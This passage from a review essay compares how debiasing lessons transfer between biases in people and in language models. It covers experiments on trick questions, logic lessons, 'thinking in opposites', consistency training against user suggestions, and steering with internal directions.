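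This is positive but modest transfer, somewhere between steps 3 and 4, depending on whether prejudice about religion counts as the same bias as prejudice about gender. When the method includes revision, the result may not require any transfer, because the model receives the exercise again with every test question and can apply the steps to a religious stereotype without having learned them from examples about gender.

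### Revision as a reminder

With guided revision, a developer can attach the lesson to every prompt, which provides the cue that Kahneman said the world doesn't. Revision roughly doubled the time per answer but caused no general loss of accuracy on three tests of ordinary reasoning.

This makes transfer less important for models than for people, as long as the developer knows which reminder to give. Raj and colleagues' reminder warned of possible stereotypes, and every question in their bias tests was about stereotypes. In ordinary use, a developer would have to guess which bias might matter or use a more general instruction. *Self-Adaptive Cognitive Debiasing for Large Language Models in Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a more general procedure for errors of judgment. The model checks the prompt for cognitive bias, identifies the type, rewrites the prompt to remove the bias, and repeats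 these steps if necessary.

Reminders don't always help, though. Wang and colleagues also tried instructing their models to resist social pressure and ignore distractions. On the test set, when the prompt included a remark that the majority favored a wrong answer, these instructions raised the 1.7B model's accuracy from 68.3 to 75.4 percent but lowered the 4B model's from 70.1 to 64.9 percent. On the validation set, they lowered the 4B model's accuracy from 66.2 to 40.9 percent when the prompt contained no biasing cue. Raj and colleagues' reminder may have worked better because it came after a first answer and set out specific steps, but nobody has compared the two kinds of reminder on the same bias.

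## Whether different biases share a cause that training can reach

A correction can spread from one bias to another only if the two have something in common that the training changes. Tiredness, for example, makes people worse at almost every kind of reasoning, but a lesson on confirmation bias doesn't make them less tired.

The common element could be a habit of checking a first answer, which should help against any bias that makes a wrong answer tempting. It could instead be a rule, such as the law of large numbers, which corrects errors that look different from each other. In a language model, it could also be a tendency to give whatever answer the prompt favours, whether that answer is attributed to a user, a majority or an expert.

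If training taught the model a habit of checking, the correction would extend to almost every bias. If it taught a rule, the correction would extend only to the errors that the rule explains. If it taught the model to resist pressure, the model should do better on other cues that push it towards an answer, but not on biases that don't involve such cues.

### Correlations between biases

If one habit protected people against many biases, those who avoided one bias would tend to avoid the others. In the 2025 study of national risk analysts, Heerma van Voss and colleagues measured both confirmation bias and bias blind spot, which allows a small test of this. Scores on the two were unrelated, with no correlation above 0.09 among the analysts or 0.03 among the students (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

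The changes after the lesson are more relevant to training. Both biases fell on average, but how much a person's confirmation bias fell was barely related to how much their blind spot shrank. The correlations between the two changes were below 0.10 among the 56 analysts and below 0.04 among the 116 students. A study this small could easily have missed a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

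However, bias blind spot is unusual because the questionnaire measures how biased people think they are compared with others. Someone can test hypotheses well and still overestimate their own objectivity. Two biases that both involve solving problems might be more closely related.

Unreliable tests also make biases look less related than they are. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 will appear as 0.2. *Identifying obstacles to transfer of critical thinking skills* (2021) notes that several studies have found low reliability in tests that combine different bias problems.

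Even accurate correlations between biases would not show whether they share a cause that training can change. Two biases might be correlated because intelligence helps people avoid both, and a short course won't raise intelligence. Two others might be uncorrelated among untrained people because hardly anyone knows the rule that would correct both. The more direct test is to train people on one kind of problem and see whether they improve on another.

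### A lesson on one trick question

In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) tested whether a short explanation of the bat-and-ball puzzle would help people with it and with other problems. In the puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people say 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

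In their second experiment, 47 people tried three versions of the puzzle and read an explanation after each, while 43 others tried the same versions without explanations. On new versions with other objects and numbers (step 1 on the five-step scale), the share of correct answers rose by 47 percentage points in the trained group and 6 in the control group.

The researchers worried that people might have learned only to halve their first answer, so they added a puzzle about a bat and two balls, which has the same logic but needs a further division. Correct answers rose by 27 points in the trained group and 8 in the control group. Subtracting the control group's gains gives a transfer ratio of about 0.47 for this new format (step 2). The people who started halving their answers were mostly those who hadn't understood the lesson.

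The trained group improved no more than the control group on other trick questions (step 4), though both groups improved somewhat the second time. One question asks what place you are in if you pass the runner in second place, and the tempting answer is first. Another asks how long 40 carpenters need to make 40 chairs if four carpenters make four chairs in four hours. Training didn't improve performance on simple arithmetic problems either.

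These trick questions are a good test of a checking habit, because each has a tempting wrong answer that people can catch with a moment's thought. The explanations even showed people how to check an answer by adding up the two prices. But there were only two such questions before the training and two after it, so the experiment could have missed a small gain.

People's first answers are the most useful clue to why the lesson stayed narrow. Boissin and colleagues asked people to answer each problem twice, first within eight seconds while remembering a pattern of crosses, and then with unlimited time. Training improved the quick answers by 46 points, almost as much as the slow ones. So most of those who improved had learned to see the right answer to this puzzle almost immediately, rather than to pause and correct a mistake, and this doesn't help them solve a problem about carpenters.

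Some people kept giving the wrong answer after training but became noticeably less confident in their quick answers. That might be the start of a more general caution, but the researchers didn't collect confidence ratings on the other trick questions, so the experiment can't show whether their confidence fell on those too.

Of the 47 trained people, 34 returned two months later, and they had kept nearly three quarters of their original gain. They solved 12 percent of the standard puzzles before training, 66 percent just after it, and 52 percent when they returned.

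The same method works on other biases when each gets its own explanation. *Debiasing System 1* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2022) applied it to base-rate neglect and to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking two things together are more likely than one of them alone. In *Adieu Bias*, Franiatte, Boissin and colleagues (2024) taught 70 French speakers about these two biases and the bat-and-ball puzzle in a session of about an hour, while a control group of 77 solved the same problems without explanations. Immediately after each explanation, most of the trained group answered correctly, again without needing time to reflect.

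The French experiment could also better test transfer between biases. People worked through the three kinds of problem in random order and took a test before each lesson. If a lesson on base rates helped with the conjunction fallacy, trained people should already have scored higher than the control group on the test before their second or third lesson. Franiatte and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone could check this.

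None of these lessons told people to stop and check their answers in general, so a course that teaches this habit directly might still work. But resisting a tempting answer may not be enough, because a person also needs to know the rule that gives the right one. In *Helping Reasoners Succeed in the Wason Selection Task*, Rossi, Cassotti and colleagues (2015) found that people who learned to resist the tempting answer to Wason's card puzzle did not necessarily find the logical one.

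### Lessons in logic

A Dutch group that includes Lara van Peppen and Anita Heijltjes has studied whether such rules carry over from one kind of bias problem to another. In *Identifying obstacles to transfer of critical thinking skills*, students watched a 15-minute video and then practised judging whether arguments were valid. Belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, made this difficult. One argument was roughly this: if a country develops a vaccine against a virus, the risk of that virus is higher there than elsewhere; the Netherlands has developed a vaccine against HIV; so the risk of HIV is higher in the Netherlands. The conclusion is hard to believe, but it follows from the premises.

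The students then judged similar arguments on new topics (step 1) and arguments inside short news articles (step 2). They also solved card puzzles, which the lesson hadn't covered. One puzzle asked them to check the rule that an unnatural death leads to an autopsy by choosing which of four files to open, marked "unnatural", "natural", "autopsy" and "no autopsy". The right choices are "unnatural" and "no autopsy", because only these could contain a case that breaks the rule.

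The card puzzles mainly test for confirmation bias, so they count as step 4, but the same logic solves them. Someone who has learned that "if A then B" and "not B" together imply "not A" knows enough to see why the "no autopsy" file matters. The table shows average scores as a percentage of the maximum, for 188 psychology students in a laboratory and 97 science students in a classroom.

| | Laboratory | Classroom |
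|---|---|---|
| Arguments on new topics (step 1) | 42% → 65% | 38% → 65% |
| Arguments in news articles (step 2) | 25% → 61% | 22% → 52% |
| Card puzzles (step 4) | 17% → 35% | 17% → 36% |

*Identifying obstacles to transfer of critical thinking skills* describes the gains as largest on new topics, smaller on news articles and smallest on card puzzles. That order holds for the raw scores, but the tests had different maximums. As a percentage of the maximum, the gain on news articles was the largest in both experiments. The gain on card puzzles was about 18 points, which gives a transfer ratio of roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

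This is more promising than the bat-and-ball result, and it suggests that teaching a rule for one bias can reduce another when the same rule corrects both. The ratio is probably too high, because there was no untrained group and some of the gain may have come from taking the tests twice. Scores on the card puzzles also remained low. The experiments are therefore only weak evidence that the lesson itself reduced a second bias.

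The group's earlier attempts to increase transfer had failed. In *Effects of Self-explaining on Learning and Transfer of Critical Thinking Skills* (van Peppen, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2018), students explained the solutions to themselves during practice, which had no effect on transfer and lowered scores on some of the problems they had practised. In *Enhancing students' critical thinking skills* (van Peppen, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2021), some of the 170 students compared correct solutions with incorrect ones, but this didn't produce transfer either. Mixing different kinds of practice problems and testing students repeatedly also failed to increase transfer.

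These results are weaker evidence against transfer than they seem, because several of the studies didn't test students on the new problems before the lesson. Those studies could show whether one teaching method led to more transfer than another, but not whether students had improved.

### Recognising and applying a rule

A shared rule is useful only if people notice that it applies. In experiments published in 1980 and 1983, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups along many roads at once, because a large force on any one road would set off mines. The readers then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Many readers didn't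 use the story until the experimenters hinted that it might help.

To test whether debiasing fails in the same way, *Identifying obstacles* gave students different amounts of help with the news articles and card puzzles. One group got no help. Another got a hint that the rules from the lesson applied, and a third got the hint after trying to write the rules down from memory. The last group got the hint and a sheet listing the rules.

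None of this help made a significant difference, so the students probably struggled mainly to apply the rules. For each card puzzle, they had to work through all four forms of argument from the lesson, which is hard even with the rules in view. But the laboratory experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a small benefit. The students also knew they were in a critical thinking lesson, and had already been told in the video that its principles applied to other tasks. People were given no such hint with the general's story, and they get none when they make a sales forecast.

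Reminding people that a rule applies may not be enough, because they may still be unable to use it to solve the problem. A language model reminded of the rule in every prompt may likewise apply it badly.

### Four families of bias inside models

In models, researchers can look for a shared cause more directly, by examining and changing the activity inside them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, did this for four families of bias:

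- judgment biases, such as giving a higher estimate after seeing an irrelevant high number
- information-processing biases, such as preferring whichever of two texts comes first
- social biases, such as filling gaps in a story with stereotypes
- response biases, such as choosing the first option in a survey

They first tested three models from 2024 with and without a warning in the prompt. The warnings made the models' survey answers much less dependent on option order and raised accuracy on the social questions by 5.9 percentage points. The warnings made almost no difference to information processing and lowered accuracy on the judgment questions by 4.4 points. Within the judgment family, accuracy rose by 6.6 points on problems about framing, where equivalent descriptions lead to different choices, but fell by 21 points on problems about preferring immediate rewards.

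This is some evidence against a single cause, since a remedy for that cause should have helped with most of the biases. But the warnings differed across families, and in the printed survey example the researchers also shuffled the options, which could explain part of that improvement.

Next, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect whether the guidance in each prompt encouraged a bias ("items listed first often feel more prominent") or discouraged it. The probes were right 97.8 percent of the time on average.

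Despite their high accuracy, the probes may have detected the wording of the prompts rather than the biases themselves. In an earlier version, only one of the two prompts contained guidance, and Huang and colleagues rejected the near-perfect results because the probes worked even in the model's earliest layers, before it had processed much of the meaning. In the new version both prompts contain guidance, but their wording still differs, and accuracy was again nearly perfect at most layers for three of the four families. Huang and colleagues also probed each family separately, so the results can't show whether different families share a representation.

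The last experiment comes closest to testing for a shared cause. The researchers averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two kinds of prompt to get a direction. They then subtracted a multiple of that direction while the model answered questions, a method known as steering. Directions from the same family reduced the share of biased answers by 0.14 on average, and directions from a different family reduced it by 0.13.

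This result is weak evidence that the four families have almost everything in common, because random directions worked about as well when Huang and colleagues tried them. At the same steering strength, the families' own directions reduced the share of biased answers by an average of 0.12, and random directions reduced it by 0.11. The difference was not significant in any of the eight comparisons, and random directions did slightly better in three.

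*CogBias* says in its main text that the learned directions capture "broad bias-relevant structure", but says in an appendix that the results fit a general disturbance of the model. The appendix's explanation is more convincing. If almost any strong enough disturbance reduces biased answers, we can't infer anything about what the biases share from success across families.

The method is also less practical than the abstract suggests. The abstract reports a 26 to 32 percent reduction in bias with negligible damage to Llama's other abilities, but these results come from different settings. Llama kept its abilities at a much weaker steering strength, which reduced bias by only 5 to 9 percent. Steering also leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so even a clear result would not have shown whether training can reach a shared cause.

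### Biases from pretraining

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky asked which stage of training gives models their biases. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, one associated with each model. They ran each combination three times and measured 32 biases. If the biases came from the instruction data, models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar patterns of bias, whereas if they came from pretraining, models with the same starting point should be more alike.

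The pretrained model mattered more than the instruction data. The researchers scored how well the models' patterns of bias fell into groups, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. They found the same result in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. A score of 0.104 is still low, so models with the same pretraining differed considerably in their biases.

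Fine-tuning can also change individual biases greatly. On a scale from −1 to 1, one measure of belief bias went from 0.04 to −0.32 in the original fine-tuned version of OLMo, and from −0.03 to 0.50 in the original fine-tuned version of T5. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most versions of each model still had a bias in the same direction as the original fine-tuned version. Pretraining seems to influence a bias's direction, but fine-tuning helps determine its strength.

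The results are also evidence against the biases sharing a single cause that fine-tuning strengthens or weakens as a whole. In T5, fine-tuning increased all three of the biases that the researchers examined most closely. In OLMo, it increased one and decreased the other two.

This suggests that a light correction would strongly affect the bias it targets but have little effect on biases with other origins. Each set of instruction data contained roughly 350,000 examples, yet the influence of pretraining was still visible. Chua and colleagues used only 10,000 prompts with a user's suggestion, and Raj and colleagues used 500 worked examples. Training on that scale is unlikely to remove whatever pretraining contributed to dozens of other biases. The comparison isn't exact, because the instruction data weren't designed to correct biases, and a targeted correction can do more with fewer examples.

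Deference to users may be easier to correct, because models seem to learn to give in to objections mainly during later training. If they learn a general tendency to agree with whatever answer the prompt suggests, training against one cue could weaken their response to others. That would fit the results for GPT-3.5, where the correction spread to most of the misleading cues but not to answer order, which doesn't suggest an answer. But such a tendency doesn't explain why training against a user's suggestion made some smaller models more susceptible to wrong arguments, so even the cues that do suggest an answer probably don't all work the same way.

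## How well the human pattern predicts the model results

The three positions imply different patterns across the five transfer steps. If gains are narrow, a correction should work on new items (step 1), weaken in a new format (step 2) and mostly disappear in later steps. If a well-taught correction carries over, a model should keep nearly all of its gain in a new format and much of it in a new subject (step 3). Supporters of this view make no firm prediction about transfer to a different bias (step 4) unless the same rule corrects both biases, and they don't expect better reasoning in general (step 5).

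The position that models are too different from people is harder to test, because it is mostly a caution against using people to predict models. But if it is right, knowing where corrections spread in people should help little in guessing where they spread in models.

### One lesson for people and models

Studies of people and studies of models have mostly used different lessons about different biases. The closest thing to a shared lesson is "thinking in opposites", a method for Wason's number puzzle. The solver names a feature of the example 2, 4, 6, such as "ascending", and then tests a triple with the opposite feature, such as 6, 4, 2. *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process* (Branchini, Burro and Bianchi, 2023) found that this helped people discover the rule. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*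 (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) then compared the method with an active control, in which people listed the features but not their opposites. With 60 people in each group, 78 percent of those taught to think in opposites found the rule, compared with 38 percent of the active control group and 37 percent of those with no lesson.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted the lesson for language models. Across six models that reason before answering, putting the lesson in the prompt raised the success rate by an average of 12 percentage points. The researchers then fine-tuned models on tests that a model had proposed while following the lesson, but left the lesson out of the prompt. They tested the fine-tuned models on new number rules and on a puzzle about which objects switch on a machine. The table shows the models' success rates and the transfer ratio,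 which is calculated from the gains in those rates.

| | New number rules | Objects and machine | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on its own tests | 21% → 35% | 32% → 34% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on the 32B model's tests | 21% → 59% | 32% → 38% | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on its own tests | 41% → 64% | 57% → 77% | 0.90 |

The larger model transferred nearly all of its gain and proposed more tests that could prove its guess wrong on both puzzles. The smaller model transferred almost nothing, even when its gain on number rules was very large, so how well a model learns a lesson can be a poor guide to how widely it will use it. Jhaveri and colleagues didn't fine-tune the 32B model on its own games without the lesson, so some of its gain could come from practice at the alternating guesses and tests that both puzzles share.

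Performance in mathematics, by contrast, did improve. Models attempted competition problems and had up to five more tries after a wrong answer. Training the 8B model on its own tests raised the share of problems it eventually solved from 33 to 60 percent in one set and from 30 to 40 percent in another. The 32B model's gains were small and not statistically significant, perhaps because it had less room to improve. These scores include problems solved at the first attempt, so they don't measure self-correction alone. Still, the model that failed to transfer to a similar puzzle improved on a much less similar task, which is hard to reconcile with gains that shrink steadily as tasks become less like the training task.

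The human experiments can't provide a matching ratio because nobody tested the trained people on another puzzle. The trained people also worked on the number puzzle straight after the lesson, using a sheet with a column for writing down opposites, which is closer to putting the lesson in a model's prompt than to fine-tuning. The success rates aren't comparable either, since people had three guesses at one rule and each model had dozens of guesses at each of many rules.

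### The five steps compared

The table combines these results with those from the earlier sections.

| Step | People | Models | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Same bias, new items | Gains, usually modest | Gains, often large | Yes |
| 2. Same bias, new format | Full transfer in one game, about half for the puzzle with two balls | From nearly full transfer to none, with failures when a cue moves | Partly; models are less reliable |
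| 3. New subject or unprompted real decision | Perhaps half to two thirds of the trained gain, soon after training | About two thirds from flights to hotels; unprompted real tasks untested | Yes for new subjects, otherwise unknown |
| 4. A different bias | None on trick questions, some on card puzzles that used the same logic; barely tested | From a worse bias to a full-sized gain, depending on the cue, model and method | Unknown |
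| 5. General reasoning | No reliable gain | None from learning to ignore a cue, some from games and rule discovery | Only for cue training |

All three positions are consistent with step 1, so agreement there proves little. Some of the gains are also small. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), reports that a model corrected on one dataset answered 44.3 percent of anchoring questions from another dataset correctly, up from 37.7 percent. If each question had two options, as the A and B labels suggest, the corrected model still did worse than guessing.

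The narrow view fits the results best at step 5, at least for training against a cue. It fits worst at step 3, where both the statistics lessons for people and Bayesian teaching for models carried over to new subjects. The step 3 results support the view that a well-taught procedure carries over, although Bayesian teaching trained models to use evidence rather than to ignore a cue.

The human results are most misleading at step 2, where people did well. When Gupta and colleagues trained Llama to keep its internal activity the same with and without a suggestion, other kinds of cue lost about a fifth of their influence, but the same suggestion lost less than a tenth when it came at the end of the prompt. The correction transferred better to some different biases than to a small change in format, which is good evidence that models differ from people.

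The human studies were better at predicting which teaching methods would work. Nikolaidis describes experiments in which people who practised in random order learned more slowly but did better ten days later than people who practised in fixed blocks. Varied wording also helped GPT-3.5 generalize the correction, although varying the suggestion's position had mixed results on Llama.

### The transfer ratio for consistency training

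Chua and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5 is the clearest evidence that the gains from debiasing training are not strictly limited to the trained bias. Training the model to ignore a user's suggestion reduced its bias toward such suggestions by 86 percent and the eight untrained biases by 37 percent on average, a transfer ratio of 0.43 (37/86).

Some of this came from fine-tuning in general, since the control model's reductions were 28 percent on the suggestion and 12 percent on the other biases. Subtracting these leaves 58 and 25 percentage points, and the ratio is still 0.43. The match is a coincidence, but it means that fine-tuning in general doesn't explain away the transfer.

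The choice of units matters more. In percentage points, the bias from the suggestion fell by 20 (from 23 to 3) and the others fell by 16 (from 43 to 27), a ratio of 0.80, or 0.85 after subtracting the control. In percentage terms, the reductions were 87% and 37%, a ratio of 0.43. This is the fairer comparison because the bias from the suggestion could fall by at most 23 points.

A strict version of the narrow view predicts a ratio near zero, but GPT-3.5's ratio is 0.43. That figure is compatible with a milder version, in which most of the benefit stays with the trained cue. The same calculation for this method in Gupta and colleagues' experiment gives about 0.3 on Gemma and zero on Llama. Rate matching gives about 0.6 on both, although Gemma's new tendency to answer D inflates its figure. The strict prediction was therefore right for one combination of model and method but fails as a general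 rule.

### Whether similarity predicts transfer

The theory of common elements suggests that a correction should spread furthest to the biases most similar to the one corrected. But the two biases that Chua and colleagues thought were perhaps most similar to a user's suggestion had very different ratios, 0.29 for wrong examples and 0.74 for planted answers. The ratio for black squares, a dissimilar bias, was between them at 0.41.

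The black squares are a weaker counterexample than they seem, because the control alone reduced their influence by a third. Beyond the control's reduction, training against the suggestion removed 25 percent of the original bias from the squares, 21 percent from planted answers and 49 percent from wrong examples. But it also removed 45 percent from the irrelevant fact, so similarity still doesn't explain why the bias from planted answers fell so little.

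The results for these eight biases show that similarity, as the researchers judged it, doesn't always predict the model results, but they are too few to show that it doesn't matter. With this sample size, a correlation has to be about 0.7 or higher to be statistically significant, so a fairly strong relationship could go unnoticed. The researchers also picked out the two similar biases while discussing their results, and they didn't rank the other six. The order may also be specific to GPT-3.5. On Gemma, the same method halved the influence of planted answers but didn't clearly improve results on wrong examples.

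Wang and colleagues used majority remarks as the trained cue in their reinforcement-learning experiment. In the smallest model, the share of answers that stayed the same when a cue favoured the wrong option rose by 18 percentage points for majorities, 14 for authorities, 6 for distracting remarks and 5 for answer order, as expected if training transfers more to similar cues. But in Llama-3.2-3B, it rose by 27 points for authorities and only 19 for majorities. The 4B model gained most on distracting remarks, though its starting figure for them is doubtful.

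How well the training transfers may depend more on whether the prompt contains something to ignore than on how closely that material resembles the trained cue. Answer-order bias, the only one of these biases that adds nothing to the prompt, improved least in GPT-3.5 and in both models that Wang and colleagues tested on it. But this explanation doesn't account for the poor results on wrong arguments.

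### Why the two records are hard to compare

Researchers rarely test people on biases the training didn't cover, and they rarely test corrected models on real tasks that give no hint of a bias. The comparison is therefore weakest at steps 3 and 4, where the positions differ most.

A model also counts as one learner, even when it is trained several times. Chua and colleagues averaged eight fine-tuning runs, but all eight started from GPT-3.5 and used the same data, which is more like teaching one person eight times than teaching eight people. The runs show how much chance in training affects the result, but they give little evidence about how other models would respond.

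The units also differ. Studies of people often divide a gain by the standard deviation across participants, which has no equivalent for a single model. Percentage reductions are hard to compare because their practical benefit depends on the starting rate. Halving a bias lowers it by 5 percentage points if it starts at 10 percent, but by 40 points if it starts at 80 percent.

Most of the tests of untrained cues were multiple-choice, including all of Wang and colleagues' tests. The apparent transfer between biases may partly be a habit of answering multiple-choice questions that include a stray remark. The model might not apply that habit to other kinds of tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet.

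Giving people and models the same problems wouldn't be enough to make the comparison fair. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the usual biased errors on classic tests and cites evidence that models often pass such tests by recognising familiar wording. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), every model's average score moved in the opposite direction to the human biases, except for anchoring, so a lesson designed to correct people could make such a model worse.

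### A study that would decide between the positions

None of the studies described here trained people and language models on the same bias and then tested both for transfer. The experiment in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025) is a good starting point for such a study. Its 305 participants learned each plant's summer and winter positions on a circle, which were always a fixed angle apart. They then learned a new set of plants, for which the angle was the same or differed by 30 or 180 degrees. Each participant was paired with a neural network trained on the same plants in the same order.

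In both people and networks, knowing the old angle helped more when the new angle was closer to it. The networks were far simpler than language models, and the task did not involve bias. But Holton and colleagues set the distances between angles before they had any results, which avoids the circular reasoning that has been a problem for the theory of common elements.

A debiasing version could use the lesson on thinking in opposites. The researchers would first have to check that current models still need it, since Gemini 2.5 Pro found 73 percent of the number rules without help. Independent raters would judge how far each test was from the lesson in subject, format and purpose, and publish their ratings before the training began. People and models would then answer the same newly written questions. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) made this kind of comparison with everyday problems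 and found that changing a single word caused similar errors in people and models.

The human control group would list features without their opposites, and the control models would train on their own games without the lesson. The study would need several model families and about 175 people per group to detect a gain of 0.3 standard deviations. The last test would be unannounced and would come weeks later for people and after unrelated fine-tuning for models. The task could be to find an error in a set of accounts where the obvious explanation is wrong.

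Strong transfer to a different bias would count against the narrow view, for example if people and most of the models kept at least half of their gain after subtracting the control group's gain. The view that good teaching carries over would be less plausible if a varied lesson worked well on new number rules but made no difference to the accounts. The view that models are too different for the human record to apply would be hard to maintain if most models made their largest gains on the same tests as people, and people's gains predicted the models' results better than the raters' judgments of similarity did.
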